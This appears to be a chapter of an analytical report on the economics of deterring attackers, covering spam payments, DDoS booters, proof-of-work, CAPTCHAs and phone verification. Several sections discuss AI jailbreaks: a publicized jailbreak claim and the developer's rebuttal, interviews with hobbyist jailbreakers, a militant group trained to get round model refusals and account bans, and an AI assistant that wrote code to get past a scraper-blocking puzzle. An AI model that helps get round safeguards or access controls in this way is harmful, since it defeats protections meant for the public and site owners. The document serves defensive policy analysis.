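A spammer who makes many sales also has to collect many payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed the spam business from the email to the bank. They gathered three months of spam from sources that included captured botnets (networks of infected computers) such as Storm. According to Softpedia (2011), they started with about a billion messages and narrowed them down to some 300 million that advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software. They traced the web addresses and servers behind these offers, then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

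A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised products. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* reports that the researchers regarded payment as one of the weakest links in the business. One bank in Azerbaijan processed more than 60% of the test purchases, according to the project's page at ICIR, an internet research center in Berkeley.

The researchers suggested acting on the buyers' side, where American banks had issued most of the cards. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* explains that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to banks that served known spammers. Similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling. A spammer can set up a new website quickly, but getting a new bank means persuading it to take on a business that other banks have dropped. One refusal by a card company would affect every message the spammer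 sent, no matter how many computers were used to send them.

The test purchases do not show how much money went through each bank, because spammers' sales may have been spread differently from the researchers' orders. They also cover only one short period and do not show how fast spammers would have found other banks. Still, because payments were concentrated, defenders had an option that they lack against someone who breaks in to destroy files and doesn't need to collect money.

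### When one success is enough

A block rate that bankrupts a spammer may only delay a saboteur, who needs to get through once.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a defense that blocks 99% of attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Number of attempts | Defense blocks 99% | Defense blocks 99.9% |
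|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Against the weaker defense, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A defense that lets through a tenth as many attempts forces the attacker to make about ten times as many for the same chance of success. That helps a great deal if each attempt takes a week of skilled work, but hardly at all if a script can make a thousand attempts overnight.

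Some attackers run out of money before their first success. Herley's 2012 paper describes a hypothetical attacker who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. With a budget of $10,000, this attacker has a roughly 60% chance of running out of money before succeeding once. Even after 1,000 attempts and $20,000, the chance of having had no success is 37%. An attacker in this position can't tell whether the method would work with more attempts or will never work.

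### When attempts are not independent

The calculation above assumes that attempts are independent. If an attacker sends the same file to the same filter a hundred times, the filter will probably return the same result each time, so the attacker learns no more than from one attempt. If a hundred attempts consist of ten copies each of ten variants, and all copies of a variant succeed or fail together, the chance of getting through at least once is 9.6% instead of 63%.

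A 99% block rate can also hide differences between targets. Suppose one building in a hundred has an unlocked back door and the other ninety-nine are impossible to enter. A burglar who picks one building at random and tries it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of getting in. He has a good chance of finding an open door if he tries a hundred buildings at random, but that is little use if he wants the papers in one particular office.

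Both sides can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt and doubles it after every twenty failures. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%. If the defender learns instead, and halves the attacker's chance after every twenty failures, the chance of at least one success is about 32%. A block rate measured on the first few attempts is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve, unless the defender also knows which side learns faster.

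Three layers of defense that each miss 10% of attempts will together miss 0.1%, but only if their mistakes are independent. If all three miss the same kind of attempt, the attacker only needs to find that kind, and the second and third layers add little.

### When failure ends the attack

An attacker who risks arrest can't plan on a hundred attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leads to the attacker's capture with probability q. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

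**s / (s + (1 − s)q)**

On each attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability s and is caught with probability (1 − s)q. Otherwise the attacker tries again under the same conditions, so the chance of eventual success depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. With a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of capture after each failure, the attacker eventually succeeds only 17% of the time, whereas with no risk of capture, eventual success would be certain.

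This makes the ability to identify attackers especially valuable against those who need only one success. It is less clear whether this works online. Herley's 2012 paper contrasts his model with earlier ones in which the chance of getting caught was the main limit on attackers. He assumed that internet criminals face almost no such risk and are limited by costs instead. That may be reasonable for a scammer abroad, but it poorly describes an employee who tries to steal files from a company that logs every access.

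Even if nobody goes to prison, a failed attempt can be costly because it may reveal a private exploit to the defender, who can then fix the flaw it uses. If an exploit cost $100,000 to find and each use carries a 5% risk of revealing it, an attacker who still has other uses for it should add up to $5,000 to the cost of each attempt. Attackers with expensive private exploits therefore have reason to save them for important targets.

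### When one success takes many steps

Some attacks need several successes in a row, even though they seem to need only one. Herley's 2012 paper notes that online bank theft may yield nothing unless the victim has money, runs software with a particular flaw on the computer they use for banking, and has an account from which the thief can move money irreversibly.

Extra steps help the defender more when a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose an attack has five steps and each attempt at a step works half the time. If the attacker can retry a failed step without losing earlier progress, the whole attack takes ten attempts on average. If every failure forces a restart, it takes 62. When each attempt works only 1% of the time, the averages are 500 and about ten billion. An alarm that locks the attacker out after one mistake can therefore help far more than another layer the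 attacker can probe indefinitely.

Whether an attacker needs to take further steps after breaking in depends on what they want. Herley's 2016 paper discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he had been lucky, because they could have gone on to his bank account. Herley thought this was almost certainly wrong, since turning access to the bank account into money would have been much harder than getting the access. A thief would still have had most of the work to do at the point where a vandal had finished, much like someone whose harmful project needs many separate answers from an AI model.

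## Who attacks, and which costs deter them?

A cost deters attackers only if it takes away something they care about. The vandals who wiped Mat Honan's devices had no interest in his bank account, so his bank's fraud checks could not have deterred them. Which costs deter attackers therefore depends largely on whether they want money, recognition, an interesting puzzle or the success of a political or religious cause. Many people have more than one of these motives.

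### Profit

An attacker who wants money succeeds by earning more than the attack costs. Sharing the exploit usually lowers those earnings, which gave Chris Cary a reason to keep the design of his forged Sky cards secret. But an attacker can safely sell attacks that use the exploit, because customers don't have to learn how it works.

Services called "booters" sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. The operators want money, but many of their customers are probably gamers trying to knock an opponent offline, since most victims seem to be game players or gaming websites.

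Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured whether police action reduced these attacks. Many booters magnify their traffic by bouncing it off other people's servers. The researchers used five years of records from decoy servers that logged the targets of such attacks, along with the running totals that booters advertised on their websites. Operators could have inflated these totals, but both sources showed large drops in attacks at the same times.

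The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal patterns. In five periods, attacks fell significantly below the model's prediction, and each period closely matched a police action or a related event.

| Event | Estimated change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
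| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Attacks fell most after the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have disrupted the market at the same time, and the researchers concluded that news of court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks stayed down longest after HackForums, a large forum where operators advertised and customers compared services, closed its booter section. Removing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its day, reduced attacks for only three weeks. Customers seem to replace a single supplier quickly, but have more trouble when many disappear at once or when they no longer know where to find another.

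Since the researchers identified the drops first and matched them to events afterwards, some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

Advertising may have been the cheapest measure. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. On an index that started at 100 for both Britain and the United States, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

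Collier and colleagues thought the adverts undermined a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal. They doubted that customers were recalculating their chances of arrest. An earlier study found that revenue on online drug markets, where buyers presumably know they are breaking the law, rose after well-publicized sentences. Legal risk may therefore deter newcomers who were unaware of it, but have much less effect on people who have already accepted it.

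Small inconveniences also put customers off. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS's operators probably still made a profit until their arrest. Booters also need someone to keep their servers running. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues described this work as tedious and low-status, and suggested that interventions target the people who do it.

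*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines a later international operation that seized about 60 domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. The DDoS-for-hire market recovered quickly but suffered lasting disruption, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025).

Criminals who use AI for profit face a similar nuisance. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarizes an analysis of 97,895 discussion threads from underground forums. The analysis found that AI use was concentrated in low-skill, high-volume schemes such as romance scams and search-engine spam, and that most jailbreaks soon stopped working. A scammer who relies on jailbreaks therefore has to keep finding or buying new ones, which may cost more than the scheme earns.

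### Status

An attacker who wants status succeeds when other people hear about the attack. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes game cracking as a cat-and-mouse hobby that many people pursued for its own sake. But early crackers raced to be first, which suggests that recognition mattered too, at least to some of them.

Crackers who seek status earn it by sharing their work. A working copy that anyone can download proves the claim, and the cracker loses nothing when others use it. Status seekers are therefore a major source of exploits that spread widely. Closing an exploit quickly does little to discourage them, because they keep the credit for being first. A higher discovery cost deters some of them, but it can also make success more impressive.

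Legal risk is a more serious problem for status seekers, because they need a name that other people recognize. A pseudonym offers some protection, but every release under it may leave another clue for investigators. Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 seems to have persuaded the DenuvOwO group to stop, although these crackers may have had motives besides recognition.

A jailbreaker can post screenshots as proof without publishing the method, but other people must decide whether to believe them. In June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with the model's supposed internal instructions.

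Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous material.

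The public evidence is Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's account of its own investigation, and Pliny and Anthropic each had a reputation to protect. If Anthropic described the answers correctly, Pliny got past the model's refusal training but not its classifiers. Such a jailbreak can impress an audience but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so the number of publicized jailbreaks is a poor measure of how many dangerous ones exist.

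### Curiosity

A curious attacker wants to find out what a system will do, and may lose interest after finding out. In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others.

Most interviewees experimented in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some worked as professional testers or security researchers, and many mentioned the social credit that came with a good post. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw.

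Time hardly deterred these people. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and one described getting "trapped for an hour or two" without having meant to start. If people enjoy the search, a higher discovery cost may not deter them until the search becomes boring or hopeless. The developers kept updating their models, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next, which is a serious problem for a criminal who depends on the prompt but gives a curious person a new puzzle.

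Curious people benefit from sharing because others respond with ideas. One interviewee described a group of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who kept building on each other's experiments. Only one interviewee recalled any criticism for publishing jailbreaks. Sharing also helps people with worse intentions, who can copy a method that somebody else found for fun. Other interviewees shared their results as a warning. One wanted the public to see that safeguards "break down immediately" against a clever opponent.

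The interviewees all said they meant no harm. But the researchers found them through public discussions and probably missed people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves. The interviews also took place long before developers added the classifiers that protect today's strongest models, so jailbreaking one may now take more than an afternoon.

### Ideology

An ideological attacker succeeds by advancing a cause, whether through one act of sabotage or many years of fighting. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram used AI. Her report, published in July 2026, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes their accounts of using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to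 plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosives.

Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives came to train commanders between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and taught the commanders to prompt the models and get past their refusals. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Former members of the rival faction described similar training from other jihadist contacts.

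Both factions set up specialist AI teams of five to 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the models, so they passed questions up to these teams or their commanders. If a model refused to answer, the team could ask the trainers for help or try a different model. If a company blocked an account, the team moved to another one.

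The trainers had already covered much of the discovery cost in the formula, and each new team could reuse what they knew. Instructors carried the methods from camp to camp, although Biddle and colleagues expected copying between small, isolated groups to be slow. Sharing methods within a trusted network therefore helps the cause, while publishing them could alert the developers. Some extremists elsewhere are less careful. Researchers from Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, saw extremists exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

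Few of the usual deterrents seem likely to stop such a group. People already at war with the state have little to fear from a criminal charge for misusing a chatbot. The teams could manage the loss of an account because contacts abroad helped them maintain paid subscriptions on several platforms. Skilled trainers were probably harder to replace than accounts. The teams also changed accounts when one became risky to use, which suggests they worried more about exposure than about a ban.

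The study's evidence about the effects of AI is weak. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence, and that Juelich acknowledged she could not corroborate several claims. Her sources, who had left the group, described how useful they believed AI had been, but she could not determine whether it measurably improved the group's attacks. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that the interviews supported his research. He expected AI to improve what such groups can already do more than to give them new kinds of attack.

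Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods still work. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a determined group organizes itself to get around refusals and bans than of which methods work now.

### The motives compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, because the evidence comes from very different contests.

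| | Profit | Status | Curiosity | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as success** | Earning more than the attack costs | Recognition, ideally for being first | Finding out what the system will do | Advancing the cause |
| **Does sharing the exploit help?** | Rarely, though selling its use does | Yes, if the finder gets the credit | Yes, because others respond with ideas | Yes, within a trusted network |
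| **Money** | Strong deterrent | Moderate | Moderate | Weak if the group has funds |
| **Time** | Strong, because it reduces earnings | Weak if difficulty adds prestige | Weak while the search is fun | Weak if trainers share their methods |
| **Boredom** | Moderate, mainly for people who run the servers | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| **Legal risk** | Strong for newcomers, uneven for others | Strong if the attacker could be identified | Strong for people who want to stay within the law | Weak for armed groups |
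| **Loss of an account** | Strong if replacements cost more than they earn | Moderate | Moderate | Weak if spare accounts are available |
| **Public credit for reporting** | Weak without payment | Strong | Moderate | None |

Ideological attackers are the hardest to deter, so defenders must rely more on making exploits hard to find and closing them quickly. But organized groups won't report the exploits they use. The people most likely to report the same weaknesses are those who look for exploits out of curiosity or for recognition.

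### Bounties and the rules on disclosure

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw to somebody who can fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the conditions. Participants need the company's approval to join and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The company grades their findings by criteria they can't see. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

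After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they run. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

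Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argue that strict NDAs lead many jailbreakers to post their findings on X rather than join a bounty and accept indefinite silence. They also cite complaints on the forum Hacker News about the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty.

Their argument fits what Inie and colleagues heard about social credit and the wish to warn people. But the evidence is mainly personal experience and online comments, which do not show how many people published because of an NDA and how many might have published anyway. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, so Gleave knows the reporting system well but has a professional interest in how it develops.

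Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the case for secrecy until a fix exists. Anyone who publishes a working universal jailbreak spares every other attacker the work of finding one, including groups that could never have found it themselves. Traditional software security handles this with an embargo, in which the finder stays silent for a limited period, often a few months, while the company fixes the flaw, and then publishes. CERT/CC, an American coordination center, has helped researchers and companies arrange this since 1988.

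Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organization for AI. In the meantime, they would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow finders to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Finders could also warn governments and other affected developers privately. This seems a reasonable compromise for hosted models, since a finder could get credit without releasing a working exploit. A fixed deadline is harder to justify if the exploit also works on an open-weight model, because a fix would not reach copies people have already downloaded.

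Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. If they are right, a single report could protect against many related exploits.

Even a modest change in finders' behavior could matter. If ten people independently find the same jailbreak and each has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. If better terms cut each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls below 10%. It falls further if the first report leads to a fix before the others find the jailbreak.

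Public credit alone may not persuade a finder to report an exploit they could sell. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may have reason to use the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. A bounty might not have to match the black-market price, since selling to criminals brings legal risk and the buyer may not pay.

Rules against misuse can also deter people who want to help. Testing a model for harmful answers may violate the developer's terms, and the legal protections that companies offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A researcher who works under her own name could lose an account she needs for her job, while an organized group can switch to a spare one.

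Bounties also create work for the developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly support them, but warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* that sorting and managing reports could take considerable effort. They advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before launching a program and to make reports easy to track and reproduce.

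## Can a charge on every attempt stop attackers?

A charge of one hundredth of a cent per message would have ruined the pharmacy spammers of 2008, and most honest senders would hardly have noticed. But email has no way of collecting such a payment, and few people have wanted to add one. Defenders have instead asked senders and visitors for things such as computing time, a few seconds of human attention, or an identity that is hard to replace. All of these raise c, the per-attempt cost, for honest users too, and sometimes c ends up higher for them than for the attackers.

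### Paying with computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring anyone who wants to use a shared resource to first compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function. If the computation takes five seconds, someone who sends twenty emails a day needs less than two minutes of computer time, while a spammer sending a million messages needs about 58 days. Engineers call this proof-of-work because the sender has to show that a computer has done the computation.

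Adam Back came up with the same idea independently and proposed a simpler system, Hashcash, in 1997. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text changes the whole string unpredictably, so the only practical way to get a particular kind of result is to keep trying. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a scheme that works like this for email:

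1. The sender's computer writes down the recipient's address, the date and a random starting value.
2. It adds a number to the end, hashes the whole text, and checks whether the result begins with b zero bits.
3. If it doesn't, the computer changes the number and tries again.
4. When a number works, the computer sends the text along with the email. The recipient's server hashes it once to check the zeros, then confirms that the address and date are right and that nobody has used the same text before.

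When b zero bits are required, each try has a 1 in 2^b chance of working, so the sender needs about 2^b tries on average, or about a million when b is 20. The recipient needs only one to check the answer. Each extra zero bit doubles the sender's work and leaves the recipient's unchanged. About 5% of emails will take more than three times the average number of tries.

Because the text includes the recipient's address, a spammer can't solve one puzzle and use the answer on a million people. The date lets the server delete old answers instead of storing them forever. An attacker could still spend a year solving puzzles for a single future date and then flood a server on that day. To prevent this, Back suggested adding something that nobody can know in advance, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

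Computers also differ greatly in speed. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast PC in 2004 could take an hour on a handheld organizer. Later puzzles depended on memory speed, which varies much less, so the slowest machines took only about four times as long as the fastest.

### How hard would the puzzle have to be?

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, tried to find a puzzle that would stop spammers without stopping anyone else. From industry estimates, they calculated that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which would need an exemption.

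They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about a dollar. A spammer who runs a hundred machines might want to earn another dollar a day from each. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as a tenth of a cent per email. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in two dollars. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 43 seconds per email limits the machine to about that many.

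In 2004, the market price of spam was around 0.005 cents per email, so low that a two-second puzzle would have made spam unprofitable. But Laurie and Clayton expected the price to rise if puzzles made spam scarcer. About three spam emails in 100,000 led to a sale, so an advertiser who paid a tenth of a cent per email would pay about $33 per sale. Some advertisers could afford that, since a mortgage lead was worth $50.

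Many spammers used computers they had hijacked with viruses, so they didn't pay for the machines. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million such machines and calculated that reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each message would then need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, to solve.

When a spammer uses hijacked machines, the puzzle reduces how many messages each machine can send but barely changes his cost per message, because he doesn't pay for the electricity or the wear on the machines. He can make up the difference by hijacking more machines, and their owners may not notice a puzzle running in the background.

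To see who else these limits would affect, Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's outgoing email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy their machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Most emails a machine can send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Customers who send too much in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
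| Customers who send too much in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure in the first column allows for honest senders' computers being four times slower than the spammers'. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of emails and switch it off again, while a hijacked machine can run all night.

These percentages come from one provider on one day, and the estimates of global email traffic were rough, but the result doesn't depend on exact figures. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of several orders of magnitude between what honest users and spammers need, but they found a factor of four to eight.

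### Charging suspicious senders more

Most replies to Laurie and Clayton accepted their arithmetic but dropped the assumption that every sender must do the same amount of work. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed that new senders start with a hard puzzle and get an easier one after they have sent several legitimate emails. A sender who is caught spamming goes back to the hard puzzle for a set period. The same rule applies when a spammer takes over an honest person's computer, because the computer loses its good reputation the first time someone detects spam from it.

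Liu simulated the scheme with a filter that recognizes 99% of spam and mistakes 1% of legitimate email for spam. Senders needed an average of 349 seconds of computing for each spam email and 52 seconds for each legitimate one. Liu considered this acceptable for honest users, but 52 seconds is longer than the 43-second puzzle in Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, which was too long for some customers. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would need 52 minutes of computing. Removing the easy puzzle would spare known senders any computing, and would turn the system into a list of approved senders that takes a lot of computing to join.

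Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes asking the sender to solve a puzzle only when a filter suspects that a message is spam. If the filter wrongly flags an honest sender's message, the sender could then solve the puzzle instead of having the message disappear.

Both proposals need a good filter, and a filter that catches 99% of spam leaves little for the puzzle to stop. Puzzles could still help with borderline messages, where deleting an email is riskier than delaying it. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* objected to an earlier version of Liu's proposal, written with L. Jean Camp, on the grounds that proof-of-work fails on an internet full of hijacked machines. In 2009, a writer at the security blog Shostack + Friends had still not seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton. Email providers never adopted Hashcash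 widely, and a sender gains little from solving puzzles that most recipients don't ask for.

### Puzzles for AI scrapers

Proof-of-work came back in 2025 as a defense against programs that copy websites to train AI models. The online catalog at Duke University Libraries normally receives about one request per second from human visitors. It was receiving more than 40 per second when bots brought it down. The requests came from thousands of internet addresses and appeared to come from ordinary browsers.

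Duke responded with Anubis, a free program that makes each new browser solve a hash puzzle before it can enter a website. The default puzzle is to find a hash that starts with 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,000 tries. A browser that solves it can use the site for a week without solving another, so a scraper can copy 100,000 pages in that time by solving one puzzle.

The puzzles take very little computing time, even before that time is spread over so many pages. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, measured about two million hashes per second on the kind of cloud computer that Google offers for free. He used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough estimate of how many websites used it. At that speed, a scraper could solve a week's puzzles for all those websites in six minutes.

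The puzzle slows human visitors more than it slows attackers. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) roughly estimates that a program written for speed solves the default puzzle in about 1.3 milliseconds, while a browser takes 130. With page loading included, a visitor waits between one and five seconds. At two seconds each, ten million checks a day would use up 230 years of people's time each year. Text-only browsers and other software that can't run JavaScript, the programming language that web pages use, don't get in at all.

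Several sites report that Anubis worked, although by this arithmetic it should be useless. In a forum thread, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, someone from the Finnish publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi described a 60–70% drop in traffic over a few months, with no reports of human visitors being blocked. Duke found that its sites responded much faster. Neither Duke nor the Finnish services ran a controlled test, and readers who can't open a page may leave without reporting it, but a traffic drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

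The most likely explanation is that most scrapers never tried to solve the puzzle. According to *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, a post on the developer's website, the most common scrapers can't run JavaScript, and many of the rest lack the modern features that Anubis needs. A scraper that solves the puzzle gets in like any other browser. In the cost formula, Anubis adds almost nothing to c. It raises F because somebody has to rewrite the scraper, but only until that person shares the rewritten version.

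By August 2025, many AI scrapers could solve Anubis's puzzles, according to a statement by the code-hosting site Codeberg quoted by Scrappey, a company that sells scraping services. Anubis had blocked most of them for several months before that. In 2026, Zakaria's AI assistant ran into Anubis while reading a Linux mailing list and wrote a program to get past it, which Zakaria published.

Harder puzzles might not help much. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN decided against a system like Anubis partly because scrapers run on other people's computers, so their operators have little reason to care about processor time. Laurie and Clayton made the same point about spam two decades earlier.

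### Paying with attention

A CAPTCHA takes a few seconds of a person's attention. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes it as a task that is easy for humans but difficult for the programs of its time, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. It is meant to limit attackers because they can buy more computers but can't easily recruit thousands of people.

Attackers found that they could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied companies that sell the answers. The attacker's software sends the picture to the company, a worker types in the answer, and the software submits it to the website. Prices had fallen to about a dollar per thousand answers, and some workers earned half of that. Programs now solve many CAPTCHAs as well, so wages no longer set the minimum price.

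An attacker pays a tenth of a cent for each CAPTCHA answer. If an honest user whose time is worth $15 an hour spends ten seconds on the puzzle, they lose about four cents' worth of time, or forty times what the attacker pays. People with poor eyesight may take much longer, or be unable to solve it.

CAPTCHAs can still stop some attacks, depending on when the website requires them. If the pharmacy spammers had needed a CAPTCHA answer for every message, a million messages would have cost them $1,000 and earned them about $3.93 in commission. But websites usually require an answer only when somebody opens an account. If each account can send 1,000 messages before the provider closes it, the spammer needs 1,000 answers per million messages, which cost $1 in total and leave most of the commission.

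### The price of an identity

Websites make accounts harder to get by asking for something people have in limited supply, most often a phone number. The website texts a code to that number, and the user types it in. An honest user does this once and gives up some privacy, but someone who wants ten thousand accounts needs access to a lot of phone numbers.

A phone check costs an attacker only as much as the cheapest number the website accepts. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) studied how criminals got around Google's check. Over ten months, the researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts from underground sellers and examined 300,000 more that Google had shut down for abuse. Many sellers used free internet phone services, which hand out numbers without a SIM card. Others used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, which probably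 came from groups of people paid to verify accounts. The market price of an account fell by 30–40% while these sources were available, until Google made it harder to use numbers from the phone companies that sellers abused most.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (2025) tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account through a text-message check on hundreds of platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a Japanese number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. Differences in SIM card prices and in the identification buyers must show probably explain part of the gap. On messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can often see which country a number comes from, so someone posing as a local voter can't always use the cheapest number.

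Stricter checks require a payment card or a government document. These cost attackers more, but they also exclude people without the required card or document, and the company must then protect sensitive records.

### Limits and bans need somebody to apply to

A rate limit caps how many attempts one user can make in a given time, and a ban blocks the user entirely. Neither burdens well-behaved users as long as the website can tell its users apart.

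Duke's libraries have struggled to limit bot traffic to their catalog, but they can easily limit downloads of the journals they pay for. The catalog is open to anyone, and when the libraries tried limiting traffic by internet address, the bots spread their requests over more addresses than the staff could block. UNC University Libraries' *Library IT vs. the AI bots* describes the same problem at the University of North Carolina, where searches came from customers of ordinary providers such as AT&T and Verizon, and each one looked like a search a real reader might make. Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) report that the traffic disrupted the university's catalog on and off for several days. Duke's paid journals, however, require a university account. Duke temporarily blocks anyone who downloads more than 500 megabytes in half an hour, and a blocked student can't cheaply get a second account.

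If an account costs A and lasts for n attempts before the defender closes it, replacing accounts adds A/n to the cost of each attempt. The table shows this added cost for British and Japanese phone checks, assuming the check is the only cost of an account.

| Attempts before the ban | British number ($0.10) | Japanese number ($4.93) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 cent | 49 cents |
| 1,000 | 0.01 cents | 0.49 cents |
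| 100,000 | 0.0001 cents | 0.005 cents |

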